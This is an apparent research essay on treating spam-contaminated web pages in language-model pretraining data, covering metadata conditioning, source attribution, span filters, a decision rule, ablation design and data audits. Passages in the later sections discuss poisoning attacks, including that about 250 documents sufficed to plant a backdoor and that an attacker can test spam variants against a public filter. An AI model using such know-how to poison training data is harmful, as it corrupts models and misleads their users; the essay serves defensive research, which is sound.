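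Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried something similar with real web pages. For the first 90% of training, they put each page's domain name before its text, without training the model to predict the name. They left the names out for the last 10%, because a model trained only on text with domain names did badly without them.

A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten tests, compared with 55.7 for standard training. Standard training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. The researchers also tried other labels:

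| Label in front of each page | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Last part of the domain only, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Domain name | 56.7 |
| Full web address | 56.8 |
| A random string for each domain | 56.7 |
| Topic written by a language model | 56.6 |

Each score comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences mean little. The gain from domain names is more credible because it recurred with four model sizes and three datasets.

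The random strings worked as well as the real names, so the benefit seems to come from showing the model which pages come from the same site, not from the meaning of a name like "wikipedia.org". This implies that the model learns what a site is like from the site's text, including any spam left in it. The full address was hardly better than the domain name, so there is no sign that distinguishing between pages of the same site helped much. The model might therefore have trouble separating a hacked page from the clean pages around it.

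The address also affected the model's answers after training. On a test of commonsense questions, the model scored 54.7% with no address in the prompt, 60.9% with a trivia website's address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model had evidently learned to associate the addresses with different kinds of text. This is related to trust but not the same, and Gao and colleagues did not test whether the model was more likely to accept a new claim from a better site.

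Later studies have narrowed the claim. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only fine-grained labels sped up training. Combining the address with a quality score helped early on, but the final result was about the same as with no label. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that labels can make a model worse at identifying the kind of text from a short passage. Addresses therefore seem to help somewhat, but developers can't count on them in every setup.

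### Training models to name their sources

A model could also learn to report where it found a fact. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 100,000 short documents, each with an identifier and facts about two to four invented people. The researchers continued training an existing model on these documents with the identifiers inserted. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about some of the documents and give the identifier of the supporting document, and tested it on the others.

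The researchers report reasonable accuracy without much harm to the model's general ability to predict text. They had to train the model on the same facts in several arrangements, which they produced by shuffling the sentences in each document.

Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence, and the model can use all the earlier text as context. Khalifa and colleagues found that this made the model link a document's identifier to facts from neighbouring documents, which severely hurt attribution. They solved this by preventing the model from using one document as context for another. That solution can't separate a comment from the article above it on a mixed page, because both are in the same document.

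The follow-up paper, *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), replaced invented biographies with Wikipedia, Common Crawl pages and scientific papers, and added synthetic text that restates each document's facts in different ways. Using real web pages makes mixed authorship unavoidable. A model that cited the hospital for the visitor's drug recommendation would point to the correct page but attribute the claim to the wrong author, and a patient would probably take the citation as the hospital's endorsement.

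### How models weigh sources in an answer

Even a model that has learned which sources are reliable may not use this information. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with two real web passages that supported opposite answers. They counted how often the models' answers agreed with each passage.

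The models' answers agreed with a passage mainly when it was relevant to the question. Adding a sentence that stated which question the passage was about clearly helped. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect or hurt. The models dated from 2023 and included GPT-4 and Llama 2. The passages came without their web addresses, so the test covered style and content but not the reputation of a named site.

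Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, ran about 670,000 trials with 13 models to test how they respond to named sites. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a particular news site had given some figure, and asked again. They used 132 sites with known reliability ratings and assigned figures to them without regard to those ratings.

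The models barely distinguished between the sites. For each model, the rank correlation between a site's reliability and how far the answer moved was between 0.02 and 0.06. When the same figure came from two sites, the model's answer moved further for the more reliable one only 51% or 52% of the time. Popularity had about twice as much influence as reliability, although both effects were small. Larger and newer models did no better, but the newest was GPT-5, from 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

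The models could partly judge a site's reliability. When they were prompted to rate it before answering, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the site's actual reliability. Their answers then followed their own ratings much more closely, with a correlation of 0.46, but the correlation between their answers and actual reliability was still only 0.09.

Models also differ in how they respond when a prompt states how reliable a source is. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma followed 1.3% of wrong hints from a source described as 20% reliable and 58.6% from one described as 90% reliable. Claude's rates were 2.6% and 20.3%, while those of GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B changed little. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that two models moved towards a hint even when the prompt described its source as right 0% of the time, which should have counted against the hint.

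For now, a few spam comments on a hospital's website probably make little difference to how far a model trusts the hospital's name in a search result, because models hardly use a source's reputation by default. The comments could matter more if developers follow Ashkinaze and colleagues' recommendation to have models rate each source before using it, because those ratings would have to come from what the models learned in training.

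### When cleaning removes citations

Span-level filtering can delete the cues that show where a claim comes from. The line classifier from Henriksson and colleagues recognised bibliographic references, which made up 2.67% of all lines, more clearly than any other unwanted group, presumably because their format is regular. A filter based on it would therefore delete references more consistently than it deletes spam.

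Other lines with very low scores contained clues about a text's origin. One gave a patent's publication number, and another labelled the text a press release. Without that label, a company's description of its own product can look like independent reporting.

According to Henriksson and colleagues, C4's filter removes cues as small as Wikipedia's "[1]" and "[citation needed]" marks. The first shows that a claim has a source and the second shows that it needs one, so without them supported and unsupported claims look the same.

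Cleaning can also hide that a visitor wrote part of the page. UltraX, for example, is meant to remove the headers of comment sections but not the comments. On the hospital page, this could leave the drug recommendation directly below the hospital's advice with nothing to separate them.

It's uncertain how much a model loses when these cues disappear. The models that Wan and colleagues studied gave references no extra weight, which could mean that references are of little use to a model, or that these models had seen too few intact references in training to learn what they indicate. No study has separated these explanations by training otherwise identical models with and without references.

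Citations may also be less useful to a model because most of them come after the claim they support. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the tag at the end of a definition, its effect disappeared in the direct test of who an alias stood for and was weaker on other questions.

There is still a reasonable case for deleting long reference lists, because they are full of page numbers, dates and rare names that seldom recur in the training data. In this they resemble the varied junk that reduced stored knowledge in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Short in-text citations use far fewer tokens and are attached to a claim, so the case for deleting them is weaker.

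### Spam as a warning about the rest of a page

Removing spam also removes evidence that a page may be unreliable. A row of casino links on a hospital page is evidence that someone broke into the site, and an intruder who could add links could perhaps have changed the medical advice too. Comment spam is a weaker sign of trouble, since it suggests that nobody maintains the page.

Suppose that 1% of health pages contain injected links, and that 5% of those pages also contain altered advice, compared with 0.1% of the others. A model trained on pages with the links intact could learn that the advice on a page with injected links is 50 times as likely to be altered. If a filter removes the links first, the model can't distinguish those pages from the others and can learn only the average rate of about 0.15%. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

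Ravfogel and colleagues found that a model can use one false statement as a sign that the next may be false too, which gives this idea some support. But they worked with short factual sentences, and a casino link is a different kind of warning sign. A language model also reads in one direction, so spam can only affect how it processes the text that follows. The links on lines 21 to 23 of the hospital page could affect how it processes lines 24 to 40, but not the advice before them.

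Loss masking would keep the warning because the links stay in the context. The placeholders from token removal might still show that something was wrong if the filter used them only for spam. Deleting the lines leaves no sign that they were there.

The warning is probably weak in most cases. The intruders on the Indonesian university sites apparently wanted better search rankings for gambling pages and had little reason to rewrite the other text. A model that learned to distrust every page with such links would therefore discount a lot of sound advice. Someone who wanted to change medical advice would have good reason to leave out casino links, which could alert the owner to the break-in.

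## Choosing a treatment for mixed pages and testing it

A developer can choose between keeping, cutting and dropping a mixed page by estimating what each treatment would leave in the training set. The estimate needs five quantities:

- f, the share of the page's tokens that are spam;
- r, the share of that spam that the span-level filter catches;
- d, the share of good text that it cuts by mistake;
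- v, the worth of one good token to the model;
- h, the harm that one spam token does.

### The decision rule

Per token of the original page, the three treatments are worth:

keep = (1 − f)v − fh

cut = (1 − d)(1 − f)v − (1 − r)fh

drop = 0

The choice depends on h and v only through their ratio, h/v. Cutting beats keeping when h/v is above d(1 − f) / (rf), and it beats dropping when h/v is below (1 − d)(1 − f) / ((1 − r)f).

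On the invented hospital page, f is 0.1. The line classifier from Henriksson and colleagues caught about three quarters of spam lines (r = 0.75) and wrongly flagged about 9% of clean ones (d = 0.09). Cutting then leaves 819 good tokens and 25 spam tokens. The lower limit is 0.081 / 0.075, or about 1.1, and the upper limit is 0.819 / 0.025, or about 33. The table gives the worth of the whole page, with each good token worth 1.

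| h/v | Keep | Cut | Drop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 850 | 807 | 0 | Keep |
| 5 | 400 | 694 | 0 | Cut |
| 20 | −1,100 | 319 | 0 | Cut |
| 50 | −4,100 | −431 | 0 | Drop |

Without a span-level filter, the developer would keep the page if h/v were at most 9 and drop it otherwise. A filter that deleted text at random would have equal r and d, so both limits would be 9 and there would be no range where cutting is best. Cutting is therefore worth considering only if r is larger than d.

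The limits depend heavily on how much of the page is spam. With the same filter, cutting is best between about 12 and 360 when 1% of the page is spam, and between 0.12 and 3.6 when 50% is.

### Finding the mixed pages first

Most pages have no injected spam, and on those pages the filter can only remove good text. Suppose one page in 100 is like the hospital page and the other 99 are clean pages of the same length. Running the filter on all 100 removes 75 spam tokens and 8,991 good ones. This is worthwhile only if the harm from a spam token is at least about 120 times the benefit of a good one.

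Running the compute-heavy filter only on suspicious pages would avoid most of this loss. A lightweight test could flag those pages by checking for gambling words, hidden elements or links added since the last crawl.

The developer can also delete fewer kinds of lines. Henriksson and colleagues' classifier put 55% of spam lines but only about 2% of clean lines in its spam group. Deleting only that group leaves 882 good tokens and 45 spam tokens on the hospital page. For the 100 pages, the break-even ratio falls from about 120 to 36. On the hospital page alone, deleting all eight unwanted groups is better when h/v is above about 3.

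If the classifier gives each span a probability p of being spam, the same reasoning sets the threshold. Deleting the span is right when ph is larger than (1 − p)v, which means:

p > 1 / (1 + h/v)

An h/v of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, and an h/v of 9 gives 0.1. These match the two thresholds that Henriksson and colleagues tested, if all unwanted text counts as spam. The formula works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. Henriksson and colleagues adjusted theirs with Platt scaling, which fits a curve from the classifier's raw scores to the correct labels of held-out lines. A developer with a different mix of pages would have to repeat this step.

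### Limits of the rule

In a training run of fixed length, other text replaces a dropped page, so dropping the page is worth as much as that text. If a replacement token is worth c, the developer should use (h + c) / (v − c) instead of h/v. With c at 0.6v, the ratio is 1.5 even for harmless boilerplate, so cutting it from the hospital page is worthwhile. With c at 0.95v and h equal to v, the ratio is 39 and dropping the page is best. This fits the earlier finding that strict page filters work well when there is plenty of good text.

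The rule also leaves out the computing time needed to find the spam. Yu and colleagues recorded this time for ReScraper, a 0.6-billion-parameter model that extracts and cleans a page in one pass. Labeling and training took 642 hours, and processing 18 million pages then took 494 hours on H200 processors. UltraX processed the same pages in 180 hours. Training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the result took only 240 hours, so cleaning this thoroughly makes sense mainly for data that a developer will use many times or use to train a much larger model.

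Another weakness is that r and d come from line counts, while f comes from token counts. Worse, r gives all spam equal weight, regardless of harm. Suppose a filter removes all 70 tokens of gambling links and misses the 30-token drug comment. Its r is 70%. If each comment token does 100 times as much harm as a link token, the filter has removed only 70 / 3,070 of the harm, or 2.3%. A developer should therefore estimate r separately for each kind of spam and weight the results by harm.

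Harm from poisoning isn't proportional to the number of poisoned tokens either. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents to create a backdoor, whatever the size of the training set. A filter that catches 75% of such documents may well prevent the backdoor if an attacker has placed 400, since only 100 remain, but if the attacker has placed 10,000, the remaining 2,500 are still far more than enough.

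Brand preferences also don't shift in proportion to the amount of planted text. In the largest base model that Graf and colleagues trained, using a hundred times as much planted text less than doubled the shift. So the rule is a reasonable guide for ordinary spam but a poor one for deliberate attacks.

### Which treatment suits which text

| Unwanted text | Suggested treatment | How it can go wrong |
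|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | Cut it with an extractor and line rules | The rules also delete tables, headings or citations |
| Comment spam | Remove the comment section during extraction, except on forums | Honest corrections disappear, and the extractor misses sections with unusual HTML |
| Links on hacked pages | Use a clean copy from another crawl, or cut the links | The intruder may have changed other text too, and cutting hides the evidence |
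| Paid sections | Drop the section's pages and keep the rest of the site | The section has no address of its own, or contains sound syndicated articles |
| Fluent planted claims | Remove text from unvetted contributors, and check high-stakes claims elsewhere | The claim is in the article itself, or a campaign has repeated it on many sites |

For boilerplate, h is close to zero, so the developer should keep d very low. Rules that catch only the obvious menus and notices are usually enough. Zhao and colleagues found that cautious editing suited high-quality pages best, which is another reason not to try to remove every stray line from a good page.

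An extractor that can find the comment section can remove comment spam, whether crude or fluent. If it can't separate the comments, the hospital page still has 900 good tokens and 30 from the drug comment after its gambling links are removed. Dropping this page would be better than keeping it only if a comment token did more than 30 times as much harm as a good token does good. That is plausible for a false medical claim but much less so for an opinion about a film.

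The decision rule leaves out one option for hacked pages, which is to use a clean copy from another crawl. Many of the Indonesian pages were clean at some point during the survey, so an earlier or later crawl may have a copy without the links. Using that copy keeps all the advice and needs no span-level filter. A copy from before the break-in also avoids any other changes the intruder made to the text.

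Paid sections are a problem of mixed sites more than mixed pages. A casino review in a rented section of a medical site contains no medical advice, so dropping the whole page loses nothing useful. Finding these sections is difficult. A sudden change of subject under one part of a site's address is a useful sign, though it will also flag legitimate new sections.

No text classifier is likely to solve the last case in the table, so the developer has to check who could have written the text, when it appeared and whether independent sources support it. Masking cannot replace these checks, because a filter can only mask what it has found. Masking is more useful for crude spam that the developer wants the model to recognise later.

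### An ablation to compare the treatments

No study in the earlier sections compares all the treatments on pages with planted spam. An experiment could do this with five versions of the training set that differ only in how they treat the mixed pages.

| Arm | What remains of the hospital page | What the arm tests |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 900 good and 100 unwanted tokens | The effect of doing nothing |
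| Pages dropped | Nothing | Whether the good text is worth having |
| Spans cut | 819 good and 25 unwanted tokens | The span-level filter |
| Spans masked | All 1,000 tokens as context, with 844 in the loss | Whether the model benefits from the context |
| Random spans cut | On average 760 good and 84 unwanted tokens | Whether it matters which text the filter cuts |

All arms should train on the same number of tokens, with fresh clean pages making up any shortfall. There must be enough of these pages that no arm repeats its text more than another. For the masked arm, the researchers should run the comparison twice, first matching the number of tokens the model processes and then the number it learns to predict.

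In the random arm, the removed spans should match the filter's cuts in length and in distance from the ends of the page. Yu and colleagues found that 89% of the words their extraction step removed were in blocks at the start or end of a page. Random cuts through the middle of paragraphs would do more damage than cuts at the ends of the page, which would make the real filter look too good.

The experiment should also use a much higher proportion of mixed pages than the web has, perhaps half of the raw arm. If they made up 1% of the pages and a tenth of each was spam, only 0.1% of the tokens would be spam, and any effect on ordinary benchmarks would probably be too small to detect. A second, smaller experiment could use realistic proportions.

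Rathi and Radford compared their filters at several thresholds, and this experiment should too. With only one threshold, cutting spans could look worse than dropping whole documents just because the filter was too aggressive.

In the closest existing experiment, Yu and colleagues switched off ReScraper's operations one at a time. ReScraper extracts the main text of a page, then keeps the text, removes any remaining unwanted lines and strings, rewrites the text, or deletes the page. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the resulting text and scored them on the same 22 tasks as in their comparison of rules.

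| Operation switched off | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 27.3 |
| Editing | 26.7 |
| Rewriting | 25.2 |
| Deleting pages | 25.0 |
| Extraction | 22.8 |

Deleting pages mattered more than editing them, but extraction, which also cuts spans, mattered most. Editing may still be useful on hacked pages, because the typical edited page in this experiment lost one passage of about six words, and the pages that ReScraper deleted were mostly worthless throughout. The experiment also had no masked or random arm, and each score comes from one training run.

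### How many training runs

Two runs on the same data can get different scores, so researchers need to know how much scores usually vary. Yu and colleagues trained 400-million-parameter models with five random seeds on each of two datasets, and the standard deviation of the scores was about 0.4 points on both. If scores vary by a similar amount for larger models, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 0.55 points. The 0.65-point loss from switching off editing could easily be chance, while the 2.4-point loss from not deleting pages probably isn't.

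The number of runs per arm needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

n = 16σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ at 0.39, detecting a half-point difference takes about ten runs per arm. A one-point difference takes about three, plus one or two more because the formula underestimates how many runs are needed when the number is this small.

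This experiment is practical with small models. Yu and colleagues' 400-million-parameter models took 26 H200 hours each, so ten runs of each of the five arms would take 1,300 hours. Three more runs per arm at 1.4 billion parameters would add 3,600 hours. The total is about a third of what the ReScraper project used.

Other measurements suggest that the researchers shouldn't assume a small σ. A later paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, which Allen-Zhu wrote alone, reports large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Much of the variation remained when the data order was fixed and only the initial parameter values changed. Accuracy on HellaSwag was relatively stable.

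*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much the loss of 300-million-parameter models varied between runs. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting values changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. Either change alone produces nearly as much variation as both together, so giving two treatments the same starting values probably won't remove much of the noise when comparing them.

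Gao and colleagues found that the average score on ten tests had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across three runs. The runs shared the first 90% of training, so this figure probably understates the variation between fully separate runs. Even among these runs, scores on one commonsense test ranged from 63.1 to 64.8.

Training the raw arm more than once before training the others would show how large a difference must be for the experiment to detect it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) makes this argument for fine-tuning. It found that variation between training runs was about twice the usual error bar, which reflects only the choice of test questions.

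The researchers can also reduce the noise without more training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that accuracy on the ARC Challenge science test varied by 1.7 points over the last 30 saved versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. Averaging scores over the last few versions made comparisons more reliable on most tests.

A larger improvement came from replacing accuracy with bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts the text of the correct answer. Heineman and colleagues ranked 25 training sets with 150-million-parameter models and checked the rankings with 1-billion-parameter models. For the average over 30 benchmarks, the two rankings agreed on 77% of pairs of training sets with the usual scores and 84% with bits per byte. On HellaSwag, agreement rose from 74% to 95%.

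### Planting harmless test spans

The researchers can measure how much spam a filter catches by inserting known spam spans into stored copies of clean pages, much as Graf and colleagues did with comments, and checking which spans remain after each step. Benchmark scores don't measure this. Since the original pages are clean, anything else the filter removes is a false alarm, so the same test measures both r and d.

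The spans should cover the kinds of spam in the table above, including hidden links, crude comments and fluent claims. They should be harmless and easy to trace. An example is a claim that one invented brand of plaster stays on longer than another. Each kind needs about 1,000 examples, which would give a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points if r is 75%. The wording should vary, because identical examples would mostly test duplicate removal.

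After training, the claims can also help show whether the text that got past the filter had any effect on the model. Graf and colleagues' name-swapping test, applied to the invented brands, would measure this. Some brand pairs should be left out of all training pages to provide a baseline.

The researchers should plant some claims once and others 10, 100 or 1,000 times. This would show whether removing three quarters of the copies removes most of the effect or hardly any of it, which the decision rule can't predict. They should also ask the model open questions, because a small change in its preference may not change what it writes.

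A good result on this test would still be weak evidence that the filter can stop a determined attacker. The researchers choose the test spans, but an attacker can try many versions of a span against a public filter and plant the ones that pass.

### Testing trust in sources

The usual benchmarks also don't measure whether spam changes how a model treats a website. To test this, the researchers could invent several hundred health sites, each named on all of its pages. All the sites would publish equally accurate advice, but half would also carry injected links and false comments.

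After pretraining, the researchers would show the model a new claim from each site and measure how much the probability it assigns to the claim rises. They would also train the model briefly on new facts from both groups of sites and compare how well it learned them. If the injected text has damaged trust, the model in the raw arm should learn less from the affected sites than from the others, and cutting the spans should reduce that gap.

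A separate question is how far the model learns to treat the false comments as true. This effect might be stronger when a comment appears on an accurate site, which could be tested by planting the same kinds of claims on accurate and inaccurate sites. The tests should use the larger models, because the earlier experiment with reliable and unreliable tags found a noticeable effect only in models with at least about 1 billion parameters.

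### Routine checks

Few developers can repeat such an experiment for every change to a pipeline, so they also need less demanding checks. The most basic is to have people read a random sample, as *Quality at a Glance* (2021) did for 205 single-language collections from five public datasets. It found that at least 15 had no usable text, and that in many others fewer than half of the sentences were acceptable. The worst problems were in languages with little text online, where faults can go unnoticed because few developers read the language.

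In an audit for *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?* (2022), native Basque speakers rated 100 documents from each of three collections, in random order and without knowing each document's source. A developer testing a span-level filter could likewise mix kept and deleted passages and have readers rate them without showing which is which, so that the filter's decisions don't influence the ratings.

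*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes an audit in 22 languages, with 50 documents from each of four groups of crawls. On average, about 10% of the texts looked unnatural, but in some languages up to 30% did. The rate in newer Common Crawl data was about half that in the other groups. A single average for the whole collection would not have shown either difference.

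Auditors can check less in a language they can't read. *GlotCC* (2024) checked samples in 653 languages by looking for clues such as country flags, contact addresses and language codes in the HTML. These clues can show that a page is in the wrong language, but not that a fluent comment on the page is false.

Small samples also miss rare problems. If auditors find no planted claims in 100 random pages, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If one page in 10,000 has a planted claim, they would have to read about 30,000 pages for a 95% chance of finding one. It makes more sense to sample heavily from risky pages, such as those with open comment forms or text that has changed since the last crawl.

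To estimate r on real pages, auditors have to read samples of both the lines the filter deleted and the lines it kept. Suppose the filter deleted 8 million of 100 million lines, and 20% of a sample of the deleted lines were spam. It then removed about 1.6 million spam lines. If auditors also find 12 spam lines in a sample of 2,000 kept lines, about 550,000 spam lines remain and r is about 74%. Because this estimate relies on only 12 spam lines, r could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 85%.

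Removal rates take very little computation, and they show where to read more closely. A developer should compare them across sites, languages and crawls. A sudden rise on one site could come from a hack or a new page template. An unusually high rate in one language often means that a rule doesn't suit it. For example, Thai doesn't normally end sentences with a full stop, so C4's punctuation rule would delete most Thai text.

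It is also worth tracking how many pages an editing model leaves empty. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, ProX's editor deleted every line of about 5.3 million of the 21.3 million documents in one collection. Some of them presumably had nothing worth keeping, but in an example from Yu and colleagues, the editor deleted all of a page about a Texas county, including a useful article.

Finally, someone should regularly read the deleted text next to the original web page. Penedo and colleagues trained a model on the text their duplicate removal had deleted and read samples of that text, and only then discovered that the process was keeping the worse pages. Comparing the text with the original page also reveals extraction mistakes. In another of Yu and colleagues' examples, the extractor had replaced a news article about water in Africa with a sidebar of trending headlines. Both editing models then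 worked only on the headlines, and nothing in their output showed that an article was missing.
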